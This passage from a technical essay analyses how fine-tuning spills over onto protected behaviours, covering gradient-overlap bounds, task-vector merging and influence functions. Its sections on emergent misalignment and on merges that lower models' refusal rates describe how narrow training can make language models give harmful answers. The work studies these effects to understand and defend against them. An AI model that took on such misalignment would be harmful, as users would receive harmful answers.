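A model with three weights and output $\theta^\top x$, whose gradient at any input is the input itself, confirms the factor of ½ in the bound. Suppose the output at $(1,1,0)$ must rise by 1, and the only protected input is $(1,0,0)$. Gradient descent moves the weights by $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, the smallest change that produces this rise. The protected output rises by 0.5, so the spillover is $\tfrac12\times0.25=0.125$. With $\|e\|=1$, $\sigma_{\max}=\sqrt2$ and $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, the bound is also 0.125. Without the ½, the bound would be 0.25, twice the true spillover.

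Moving by $(0,1,0)$ instead of taking the gradient descent step would make the same edit without changing the protected output, and Orthogonal Gradient Descent would do exactly that. But if the protected input were $(2,2,0)$, its gradient would be parallel to the edit's, and no update could change one output without changing the other. Spillover is unavoidable for every method only in cases like this. Awasthi and colleagues call spillover unavoidable, but they prove this only for gradient descent on the edit alone.

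### Staying close to the starting weights

A common precaution is to penalise how far the weights move. In the example, adding a penalty of $\|\Delta\|^2$ to a loss of half the squared error shrinks the update to $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0)$. This halves the change in the protected output, but it also halves the edit. The harmless update $(0,1,0)$ is 41% longer than the one gradient descent found, so a distance penalty favours the update that changes the protected output.

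In practice, fine-tuning often moves the weights further than the edit requires. Reducing that excess can help, which may partly explain why Kim and colleagues' weight averaging preserved refusals. But the bound concerns the minimum movement the edit requires, and a distance penalty can reduce that minimum only by making the model learn less.

A penalty may even make the bound more relevant. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A strong distance penalty reduced the movement from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap between the model and its linearization from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed near 80%. The model learned the task about as well and behaved more like a linear one, which are the conditions the bound needs.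 (On a second task, sentiment analysis, weak penalties made the gap larger.)

Penalising changes in the *outputs* addresses the problem more directly. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty of this kind greatly reduced broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning but hindered learning when the task required a large departure from the original model.

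### The nonlinear theorem

In a nonlinear model the gradients turn as the weights move, so the update can leave the original tangent space and the outputs can depart from their linear prediction. Awasthi and colleagues control both errors by assuming that gradients change at a limited rate, at most $\beta_S$ per unit of distance for the fine-tuning inputs taken together and $\beta$ for the protected inputs on average. If gradient descent takes small enough steps and the edit is small enough, then

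$$\text{spillover}\;\ge\;c\left(\frac{\gamma\|e\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

for some constant $c$. The theorem leaves $c$ unspecified, so the lost ½ does no harm here.

The proof compares three quantities. Movement within the tangent space is at least of order $\|e\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Movement outside it is at most of order $\beta_S\sigma_{\max}\|e\|^2/\sigma_{\min}^4$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $J$, and the linearization error is at most of order $\beta\|\Delta\|^2$. Halving the edit halves the first bound but quarters the other two, so the first-order effect dominates for small edits. By contrast, the error term in Springer and colleagues' lower bound was larger than the main term early in training.

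How small the edit must be depends on $\sigma_{\min}$. Besides conditions that keep the weights where the smoothness assumptions hold, the theorem requires

$$\|e\|\;\le\;c'\,\gamma\,\sigma_{\min}^4\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{\Lambda\beta_S\sigma_{\max}^2},\;\frac{1}{\beta\sigma_{\max}^3}\right\},$$

where $c'$ is another constant and $\Lambda^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K$. This is demanding when two fine-tuning examples have nearly the same gradient, because $\sigma_{\min}$ is then close to zero. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the neural tangent kernel on 32 examples and found that its smallest eigenvalue, which equals $\sigma_{\min}^2$, was almost always near zero. A tenfold fall in that eigenvalue makes the permitted edit a hundred times smaller. Larger edits can still cause spillover, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

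There is some evidence that fine-tuning larger models is close to linear. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, compared the neural tangent kernels of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B before and during LoRA fine-tuning. For each model, the cosine similarity between the two kernels stayed above 0.99. But if a few large eigenvalues dominate the kernel, the cosine similarity can stay near 1 while the small eigenvalues change a lot, and $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the smallest.

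### Why more examples weaken the bound

Adding a fine-tuning example enlarges the tangent space, and $\gamma$ is a minimum over that space, so it can only fall or stay the same. In the three-weight model, suppose a second fine-tuning input is $(0,0,1)$ and its output is already correct. The tangent space now includes the third weight, which the protected output doesn't use, so $\gamma$ and the bound are both zero. Gradient descent makes the same update as before, so the spillover is still 0.125.

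In general, $\gamma^2$ with $m$ single-output examples cannot exceed the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of $K$. If a protected behaviour depends mostly on a few dozen directions, as refusals may, a hundred examples are enough to make the bound nearly worthless. In the linear case there is a better tool. The change in the output at any input $x$ is exactly

$$\nabla f(x)^\top J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}e ,$$

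provided that the fine-tuning gradients are linearly independent. This uses the edit that training actually makes instead of the least disruptive direction available.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested linear models, two-layer networks, and a model with one attention layer followed by a small network. Each input was a sequence of five vectors, each with 80 numbers. They pretrained each model on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, then shifted the correct answers for 8 to 100 inputs from A and fine-tuned the model on them. They measured spillover as the average squared change in the outputs on 1,000 inputs from B, without the factor ½.

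In one set of experiments, the inputs from A and B lay near two six-dimensional subspaces that shared from zero to six directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, increasing the overlap from zero to six directions raised spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. Spillover also increased with overlap at the other numbers of fine-tuning examples. When Awasthi and colleagues trained the attention model on edited examples from both populations, it fitted them well, so the large errors on B were not due to B being hard to learn.

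In these runs, gradient overlap and similarity between inputs rise together, so their effects can't be separated. A second set of experiments gave A and B the same centre but made B up to 80 times as spread out (64 times, according to the appendix). Spillover increased even though the inputs in B were further from the fine-tuning inputs on average, so distance between inputs is evidently a poor guide to which outputs will change.

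This result is not very surprising, at least for the linear model, because multiplying an input by ten multiplies both the output and the change that any given weight update makes to it by ten. Spillover grows because the outputs are larger, but the change relative to the output stays the same. Dividing spillover by the typical size of the outputs on B would make the test fairer.

Input similarity can also mislead in the other direction. For a two-layer linear network with output $a^\top Wx$, the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ is

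$$(Wx)^\top(Wx')+\|a\|^2\,x^\top x' .$$

The first layer can map orthogonal inputs to overlapping vectors and so make the first term non-zero. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) describes two tasks on which a linear model does not forget but a two-layer linear network can, although both can represent the same functions.

Awasthi and colleagues also tried a distance penalty on the attention model with 100 examples. The penalty cut the movement substantially, but spillover stayed large when the overlap was large. All the fine-tuning runs used 50 steps of Adam, whereas the theorem covers gradient descent run to convergence. Adam's rescaling can take the update outside the tangent space, so the experiments support the general mechanism more than the exact inequality.

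### Could overlap explain emergent misalignment?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called *emergent misalignment*, and according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has broad effects. Awasthi and colleagues suggest tangent-space overlap as an explanation, but they did not test it on language models, and language models normally train with a different loss.

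The theorem shows how overlap between gradients produces spillover, but not why the gradients overlap. In linear regression with evenly spread random inputs, $m$ edits of size 1 in a model with $n$ weights change other outputs by about $m/n$ in mean square. With billions of weights, this is negligible, like the effect of the random update that Springer and colleagues considered. For training on insecure code to noticeably change answers to unrelated questions in this way, the gradients for the two would have to overlap far more than random ones do.

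The first Adam step for insecure code apparently overlaps with the gradient of a model's preference for harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured a cosine of 0.0192 between the two in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 0.0000029 for a random direction. But ordinary chat data had a higher cosine, 0.0233, so this overlap doesn't distinguish the data that cause misalignment. Similarly, the bound gives how much the outputs must change but not whether they get worse.

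Some spillover seems to be generic. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on data meant to encourage no particular trait still shifted the model's traits, by about half as much as the typical spillover from data that targeted a specific trait.

The overlap that distinguishes insecure code may develop only during training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored secure and insecure code by how closely its gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 55% of the time in a Qwen model and 43% in a Mistral model (chance is 50%). In the misaligned versions, the figures were 60% and 87%. They used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks, so they could have missed overlap elsewhere. Still, a theorem based on the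 starting gradients doesn't account for overlap that appears later.

Nadaf also tried to block the effect. Removing directions associated with a reckless persona from the model's internal activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the projection. Those may have been the wrong weight directions, since they overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. Blocking directions taken from the weight updates of misaligned models reduced the preference for harmful answers more than blocking random ones did, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

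## Adding and subtracting task vectors

*Task arithmetic* builds a new model out of finished ones, with no further training. Start from a base model with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tune one copy on task A and another on task B. The *task vector* of A is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, $\tau_A=\theta_A-\theta_0$. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing models with task arithmetic*. They showed that adding a task vector to the base model improves it at that task, and that people can combine several vectors by simple addition and subtraction. The merged model is

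$$\theta_0+\alpha\,(\tau_A+\tau_B),$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale that people usually tune on validation data. Subtracting $\tau_A$ should make the model forget task A.

Non-interference here means that adding B's vector does not change performance on A. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a strict version for tasks whose inputs do not overlap. The merged model must give the same outputs as a model with only A's vector on A's inputs, and the same outputs as the base model on inputs that belong to no task.

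### Why orthogonality at the base model is not enough

Let $g_A$ and $H_A$ be the gradient and Hessian of A's loss at the base weights. Suppose $\tau_B$ is orthogonal to $g_A$, so B's vector passes a first-order check. The merged model doesn't stay at the base weights, though, because it also contains $\tau_A$. After moving along $\tau_A$, the gradient of A's loss is about $g_A+H_A\tau_A$. With $\alpha=1$, adding $\tau_B$ then changes A's loss by about

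$$g_A^\top\tau_B+\tau_A^\top H_A\,\tau_B+\tfrac12\,\tau_B^\top H_A\,\tau_B .$$

The check sets only the first term to zero. The second is a cross term, which appears only when both vectors are present.

For example, suppose A's loss is $-x+xy$, B's loss is $-y$, and training starts at $(0,0)$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives $\tau_A=(1,0)$ and $\tau_B=(0,1)$. Adding $\tau_A$ alone lowers A's loss from 0 to $-1$, and adding $\tau_B$ alone leaves it at 0. Adding both also leaves it at 0, so $\tau_B$ cancels the improvement from $\tau_A$ even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

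If fine-tuning on A reached a minimum, the gradient of A's loss at $\theta_0+\tau_A$ is zero. For a quadratic loss, the first two terms then cancel whatever their sizes, leaving only $\tfrac12\tau_B^\top H_A\tau_B$. This is the forgetting formula from continual learning, and orthogonality at the base model does not affect it.

*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the cross term exactly as the average of $\tau_A^\top H\tau_B$ over the parallelogram that the two vectors span, where $H$ is the Hessian of A's loss at each point. The term's size is at most $K\|\tau_A\|\|\tau_B\|$, where $K$ is an upper bound on the curvature in that region. Doubling the length of both vectors can therefore quadruple the term.

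People often check instead whether the two task vectors are orthogonal to *each other*, which is a weaker test still. Ji and colleagues show that it can fail with no curvature at all. Let A's score be $x-2y$ and B's be $y-2x$, with higher scores better. The vectors $(\varepsilon,0)$ and $(0,\varepsilon)$ are orthogonal, and each improves its own task by $\varepsilon$. But each also costs the other task $2\varepsilon$, so their sum leaves both tasks worse off. (Single gradient steps would have exposed the conflict, because they would point along $(1,-2)$ and $(-2,1)$, which have a cosine of $-0.8$.)

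*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a vector does no harm to task A if it lies in the null space of the matrix describing A's features. Gradient Projection Memory uses much the same condition. The condition reduces to ordinary orthogonality only if the features vary equally in every direction.

Measured cosines have predicted interference poorly in practice. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the task vectors for ten skills had an average cosine of about 0.011. Subtracting a vector suppressed the targeted skill, but retention on the nine other skills was only 57.8%, and 52% in a held-out test.

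Ji and colleagues tried using the cosine to choose which experts to merge. Each expert was a random perturbation of a language model that happened to improve it at some task. Averaging the best expert for each of two tasks improved both tasks in only 26.9% of cases. Screening the experts on both tasks and validating each merge raised that share to 49.1%. Favouring pairs with a small cosine as well raised it only slightly more, to 50.5%.

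### One step of joint training

A different defence of task arithmetic compares it with training on all the tasks together. Suppose each copy takes a single step of gradient descent, using its task's whole dataset. Then $\tau_A=-\eta g_A$ and $\tau_B=-\eta g_B$, so the merged weights are

$$\theta_0-\alpha\eta\,(g_A+g_B).$$

Suppose each of two task vectors comes from one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, starting from the same weights. Adding both vectors to those weights, scaled by $\alpha$, is exactly one step of joint training on the sum of the two losses, with learning rate $\alpha\eta$. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove this for any number of tasks, and also prove that after more than one step the two procedures differ by a curvature term of order $\eta^2$.

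The case of two tasks and $\alpha=1$ shows where that term comes from. To second order, $k$ steps on A alone lead to

$$\theta_0-k\eta\,g_A+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\eta^2H_Ag_A .$$

Joint training gives the same expression with $g_A+g_B$ in place of $g_A$ and $H_A+H_B$ in place of $H_A$. Subtracting the merged weights from the jointly trained ones leaves

$$\theta_{\text{joint}}-\theta_{\text{merged}}\approx\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,(H_Ag_B+H_Bg_A).$$

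In joint training, each step on B changes the gradient that later steps on A follow, and vice versa. Separate training misses these changes. There is one for each pair of an earlier and a later step, which gives the factor $k(k-1)/2$. This factor is 45 for 10 steps and 1,225 for 50. Zhou and colleagues' general bound grows with the same factor, multiplied by the largest Hessian norm and the largest gradient norm during training. They derive explicit values for these two norms only for simple feed-forward networks.

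Lowering the learning rate shrinks the order $\eta^2$ gap only if the number of steps stays the same. Ten steps at rate $\eta$ give $45\eta^2$, while 20 steps at half the rate cover about the same distance and give $190(\eta/2)^2=47.5\eta^2$. As with a frozen projection, taking shorter steps along the same path doesn't shrink the gap.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, restates the theorem with a version of the bound that is zero for plain averaging. That can't be right, because for two tasks and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, each pair of steps contributes $\tfrac14\eta^2(H_A-H_B)(g_A-g_B)$, which is generally not zero when both the gradients and the curvature differ between tasks.

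Joint training can itself harm a task, so the theorem does not guarantee non-interference. If the gradients of A and B along some weight are 1 and $-3$, a joint step moves that weight by $2\eta$, which raises A's loss by $2\eta$ and lowers B's by $6\eta$. Task arithmetic reproduces this conflict. In the earlier example with losses $-x+xy$ and $-y$, the merged model is likewise exactly where one joint step would have put it, and A's loss has still not fallen.

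### Merging after one epoch

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on seven vision benchmarks. They merged models after one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the data) and again after fine-tuning to convergence. The two merges performed about equally well, so the extra fine-tuning improved the merged model little or not at all.

They connect this to the theorem, which they also state in epochs. But an epoch in the theorem is a single step on the whole dataset, whereas in practice it is many steps on small batches. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch has 391 steps and therefore 76,245 pairs of steps. The exact equality doesn't apply to such a run, and Crisostomi lists the extension to small batches and to Adam as an open problem.

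A simpler explanation for the vision results is that the first epoch sets the direction and later ones mostly continue along it. The early and late task vectors would then differ mainly in length, which tuning $\alpha$ can correct. Zhou and colleagues found that the first epoch accounted for the largest share of the total gradient norm, and that the gradients of the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with that of the first.

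Crisostomi's figures look like weaker evidence because they are for the *accumulated* gradient, which includes the first epoch's. Its cosine with the first epoch's gradient was above 0.8 after two epochs and above 0.6 after ten. Mutually perpendicular steps of equal length would already give 0.71 after two steps and 0.32 after ten. The value after ten epochs is therefore more informative, although a long first epoch would also raise it.

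Another approach is to fine-tune the copies briefly, add their task vectors to the base model, and repeat from the merged weights. Zhou and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which merging more often improved the result for the same total amount of fine-tuning. Like refreshing a projection, repeated merging recomputes the gradients at the current weights each round. But it loses much of the convenience of task arithmetic, because it can't be done with finished models downloaded from the internet.

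### Does longer fine-tuning make models harder to merge?

The most thorough evidence that it does comes from Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight classification tasks and T5-Base, a language model with 220 million weights, on seven language tasks. Training lasted between 2 and 2,048 steps. The table gives the merged models' average accuracy in percent, first at the best number of steps and then at 2,048. TIES is a merging method that drops the small entries of each task vector and averages only the remaining entries whose signs agree with the majority.

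| Fine-tuned models | Plain averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full | 65.9 → 65.9 | 72.7 → 69.8 | 75.8 → 73.8 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 65.4 → 60.3 | 67.0 → 61.1 | 66.9 → 50.7 |
| T5, full | 65.2 → 65.0 | 73.7 → 70.1 | 75.7 → 72.2 |

Task arithmetic and TIES did best when the CLIP models were fine-tuned for 128 or 256 steps, although the individual models kept improving at their own tasks after that (from 88.4% after 256 steps to 90.0% after 2,048, with full fine-tuning). Plain averaging was the least accurate method under full fine-tuning, but longer training did not hurt it, probably because dividing by seven or eight makes each vector so short that extra length does no harm.

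Horoi and colleagues blame memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so late training mostly fits unusual cases. Merging then loses them, and over half of the forgotten examples came from the hardest 30%. But leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse, so memorisation can't be purely harmful. Longer vectors also allow larger cross terms, which could also explain the problem, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

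The trend is less regular in other work. *CABS+* (2026) reports that merged accuracy rises only slightly, from 80.11% after one epoch to 81.30% after three, before falling to 80.45% after ten.

For more recent language models, the best time to stop fine-tuning before merging seems to depend on the merging method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on maths, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety, then merged all five. They used validation loss to identify a stopping point, but trained with LoRA for up to five times that long. Plain averaging did best when training stopped early, and had lost 14 to 23 points by the end. TIES did best well past the identified stopping point, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did there. Task arithmetic fell in between.

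This is nearly the reverse of what Horoi and colleagues saw with LoRA on CLIP, where TIES suffered most from long training. Kozodoi and colleagues point to their larger models and higher LoRA rank (16 rather than 8) to explain the difference, and Horoi and colleagues found that higher ranks reduced the damage. The quantized base models and constant learning rate could also matter. I would not treat early stopping as a general rule for merging language models on this evidence.

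### Weight disentanglement

Early work often explained task arithmetic by the linear regime, in which the effects of two weight changes add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this explanation on CLIP by applying ordinary task vectors to the model's linear approximation. For the smallest model, the accuracy of the eight-task merge fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the merge had been relying on nonlinear effects.

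They proposed a different condition, *weight disentanglement*. A model has this property if its output splits into separate parts,

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=g_0(x)+\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t),$$

where $g_t$ is zero outside task $t$'s inputs and $g_0$ is zero on the inputs of every task. Each part can be as nonlinear as it likes. The condition is equivalent to their strict definition of non-interference, so it describes success more than it explains it. It does give something to measure, namely how often adding a second vector changes the model's predictions on the first task. In CLIP this error was small near the base weights and grew once the scales exceeded 1. Randomly initialised networks lacked the property, so pre-training must create it.

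Linearity does help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which removes the cross term from the outputs:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau_A+\tau_B)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x)^\top\tau_A+\nabla f(x)^\top\tau_B .$$

B's vector can still affect A's inputs through the last term, which is the first-order overlap that Awasthi and colleagues study. Linear fine-tuning raised the merged accuracy of the smallest model from 71.4% to 76.5%, and that of the largest from 85.1% to 88.5%, but it lowered accuracy on single tasks. The normalised scores imply that the smallest model averaged roughly 93% on individual tasks with ordinary fine-tuning and 90% with linear fine-tuning.

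Linear task vectors improved subtraction more than addition. The researchers subtracted as much of each vector as they could while keeping 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. Accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 48.4% to 24.0% with ordinary vectors and to 10.9% with linear ones. ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 61% with both types.

### When a merge collapses

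If cross terms were what ruined merged models, removing them should repair the damage. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tried this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. For each prompt, Zhu ran the base model, the model with A's vector, the model with B's, and the merged model, and computed at each layer

$$I=h^{AB}-h^{A}-h^{B}+h^{0},$$

where each $h$ is the internal state of one of the four models. This is the part of the merged state that the separate effects don't add up to.

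Subtracting $I$ from the merged model recovered little or none of the performance lost in collapsed merges. In the smaller model, removing $I$ just before the output left the collapsed coding score exactly the same in all three runs. In the larger model, subtracting $I$ recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. The loss came from each vector's separate effect and depended on the scale $\alpha$.

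This result suggests that methods aimed only at interactions between vectors may miss the larger problem, at least in merges that have already failed badly. It doesn't show that first-order theory is right, because a single long vector can do second-order damage by itself, through the term $\tfrac12\tau_B^\top H_A\tau_B$. Zhu's cross term also concerns internal states, and a loss can have a cross term even where the states add up perfectly.

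### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used task arithmetic to restore refusals after fine-tuning. They first made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then subtracted the unsafe copy's weights from the original weights to get a safety vector $\delta$, so adding $\delta$ amounts to subtracting a task vector for harmfulness. Finally, they fine-tuned the chat model on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and maths, and added half of $\delta$ to each resulting model.

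On three sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with full fine-tuning. The models kept most of their performance on the new tasks.

The method assumes that fine-tuning shifts the weights by a useful change minus some multiple $\lambda$ of $\delta$. Adding $0.5\,\delta$ then leaves a safety deficit of $(\lambda-0.5)\,\delta$, which is zero only if $\lambda$ is 0.5. The method also requires the useful change to be separable from the safety change, but Ponkshe and colleagues found considerable overlap. When they compared the main directions of weight updates, the update from maths training was closer to the alignment update than the update from harmful fine-tuning was. Adding a safety vector could therefore easily affect other abilities.

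In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), accuracy on control tasks fell as more of a toxicity vector was subtracted. It fell more slowly when the researchers first removed the components that the toxicity vector shared with other task vectors, and more slowly still when they compared it with more vectors to find those components.

Adding other vectors to a merge can also make a model less safe. In experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues, the 4-billion-weight model merged with plain averaging refused 25.5% of harmful requests when training stopped at the recommended point, and 6.0% after five times as much training. With TIES, the refusal rate rose instead, from 53.5% to 68.5% after three times as much training.

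Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the recipe that improves accuracy also improves safety, but their 2-billion-weight model is an exception. TIES gave that model its best accuracy at 1.5 to 3 times the recommended amount of training. Over that range, the model's refusal rate fell from 27.0% to 16.5%, compared with 36.0% at the recommended amount.

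## Predicting the effect of a training example with influence functions

When training damages a protected behaviour, people usually want to know which examples caused the damage. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show this, but it would take an impractical amount of compute. An *influence function* instead gives a first-order estimate of how removing or reweighting an example would change the model.

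A score near zero predicts non-interference, meaning that the behaviour would be the same without the example. Developers use such scores to select training data, and they could also use them to rule out an example as the cause of a behaviour. Guo and colleagues in effect tried this with the simplest kind of score when they selected low-conflict Alpaca examples, but these still did most of the damage that random ones did.

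### The classical formula

Suppose the trained weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Reducing the weight of one example $z$ by $\epsilon$ changes the objective to $J(\theta)-\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)$, and $\epsilon=1/N$ removes the example altogether. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta(\epsilon))=0 .$$

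Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0)=\nabla\ell_z(\theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. Removing $z$ therefore moves the weights by about $\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, and changes the loss on a test query $q$ by about

$$\frac1N\,\nabla\ell_q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z .$$

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this derivation. The inverse Hessian magnifies gradient components along flat directions, because the weights can move far in those directions with little increase in the loss. Orthogonal gradients can therefore have a large score. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have an inner product of zero, but if the curvature is 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, the formula gives $1-10=-9$ before the division by $N$.

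The formula is accurate in simple cases. For example, a model with a single weight can learn the average $\theta^*$ of $N$ numbers by minimising half the squared error. Removing the number $z$ moves the average by $(\theta^*-z)/(N-1)$, while the formula predicts $(\theta^*-z)/N$. With 100 numbers, the prediction is 1% too small.

For a neural network, though, the derivation assumes too much. It needs training to have reached a minimum, the minimum to be unique, and every eigenvalue of $H$ to be positive. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the resulting errors to five sources:

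- Retraining normally starts from new random weights, while the formula describes a change that starts from the trained ones. A network with many good minima can end up somewhere else.
- To make $H$ invertible, people add a constant to its eigenvalues. This *damping* has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
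- The formula is a linear approximation.
- Software solves the equation with $H$ only approximately.

The last two errors were at least ten times smaller than the others for most of the networks they tested, so the linear approximation was not the main problem. Influence functions gave good estimates of how the model would change if training continued from its present weights without the example, while keeping the weights and predictions close to their present values. Those estimates are useful for finding mislabelled examples, but they don't establish what the model would have been like if it had never seen the example.

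*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) shows that influence functions predict the effect of a training example less accurately as training continues. This is because the weights of models trained with and without the example drift apart, even with all randomness fixed. The paper still finds them useful for correcting a model's errors with a few steps of fine-tuning.

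### Following a perturbation through training

*Unrolled* methods drop the assumption that training ends at a minimum, and follow the effect of an example through the steps that the model actually took. Suppose training leaves $z$ out of the batch at step $s$, and the batch loss is a sum over examples. With plain gradient descent, the weights after that step differ from the original ones by $\delta=\eta\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s)$. Each later step then changes the difference, because the two runs compute their gradients at different points:

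$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta\,\big[\nabla L_t(\theta_t+\delta_t)-\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big]\approx(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t ,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss $L_t$ at the original weights. Multiplying the factors together gives the predicted change in the query's loss at the end of training:

$$\eta\;\nabla\ell_q(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_t)\right]\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s),$$

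with later steps on the left of the product.

This formula is first-order in the perturbation, meaning that doubling $\delta$ doubles the prediction, even though it contains a Hessian for every later step. It includes the curvature along the original path but leaves out how the curvature differs on the path the model would have taken without $z$. The largest missing term at each step depends on the third derivative of the loss and on the square of $\delta_t$.

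With a single weight, each factor is $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of $+1$, 500 steps shrink a perturbation to $0.99^{500}$, or 0.0066, of its original size. At a curvature of $-1$, they multiply it by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. An example whose gradient early in training has only a small component along a direction of negative curvature could therefore have a large effect by the end, and a score computed from the early gradients alone would miss it.

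Large growth also makes the linear prediction unreliable. Let the loss be $-\frac12x^2+\frac14x^4$, which has a peak at $x=0$ and valleys at $x=\pm1$, and suppose the original run stays exactly at the peak. The formula predicts that a displacement of 0.001 will grow to 0.145 after 500 steps, and the true value is 0.143. For a displacement of 0.01, it predicts 1.45, but the true value is about 0.8. After 1,000 steps, the prediction for this larger displacement is about 210, while the weight has settled near 1.

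When the curvature is positive, the unrolled formula approaches the classical one. If full-batch training sits at a minimum and leaves $z$ out of every step, each step adds $\eta g$ to the displacement, where $g$ is now the example's gradient divided by $N$. After $T$ steps the displacement is

$$\eta g\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac gh\big(1-(1-\eta h)^T\big),$$

which tends to $g/h$, the one-weight version of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z/N$. After 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it has reached 99% of that value if the curvature is 1, but only 39% if the curvature is 0.1. The classical formula therefore overstates the movement along flat directions in a short run. Damping corrects some of this, since it reduces the estimate most where the curvature is low.

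### How closely the scores match retraining

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how well unrolled scores predict real retraining, and divided the errors into three classes. *Configuration-level* errors arise when the formula doesn't match the real training procedure. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations such as the linear one. *System-level* errors, which come from rounding and small random differences between runs on the same hardware, were relatively small.

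The worst error earlier formulas made about the training configuration was to assume plain gradient descent (SGD), when most models are trained with AdamW. Removing an example from an AdamW step changes both the gradient and the running averages that set the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks how this change affects the weights and both running averages together.

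To test it, they retrained models with one example left out of one step and everything else the same. They computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. All the models in the table were trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
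| Small network, MNIST | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Small network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

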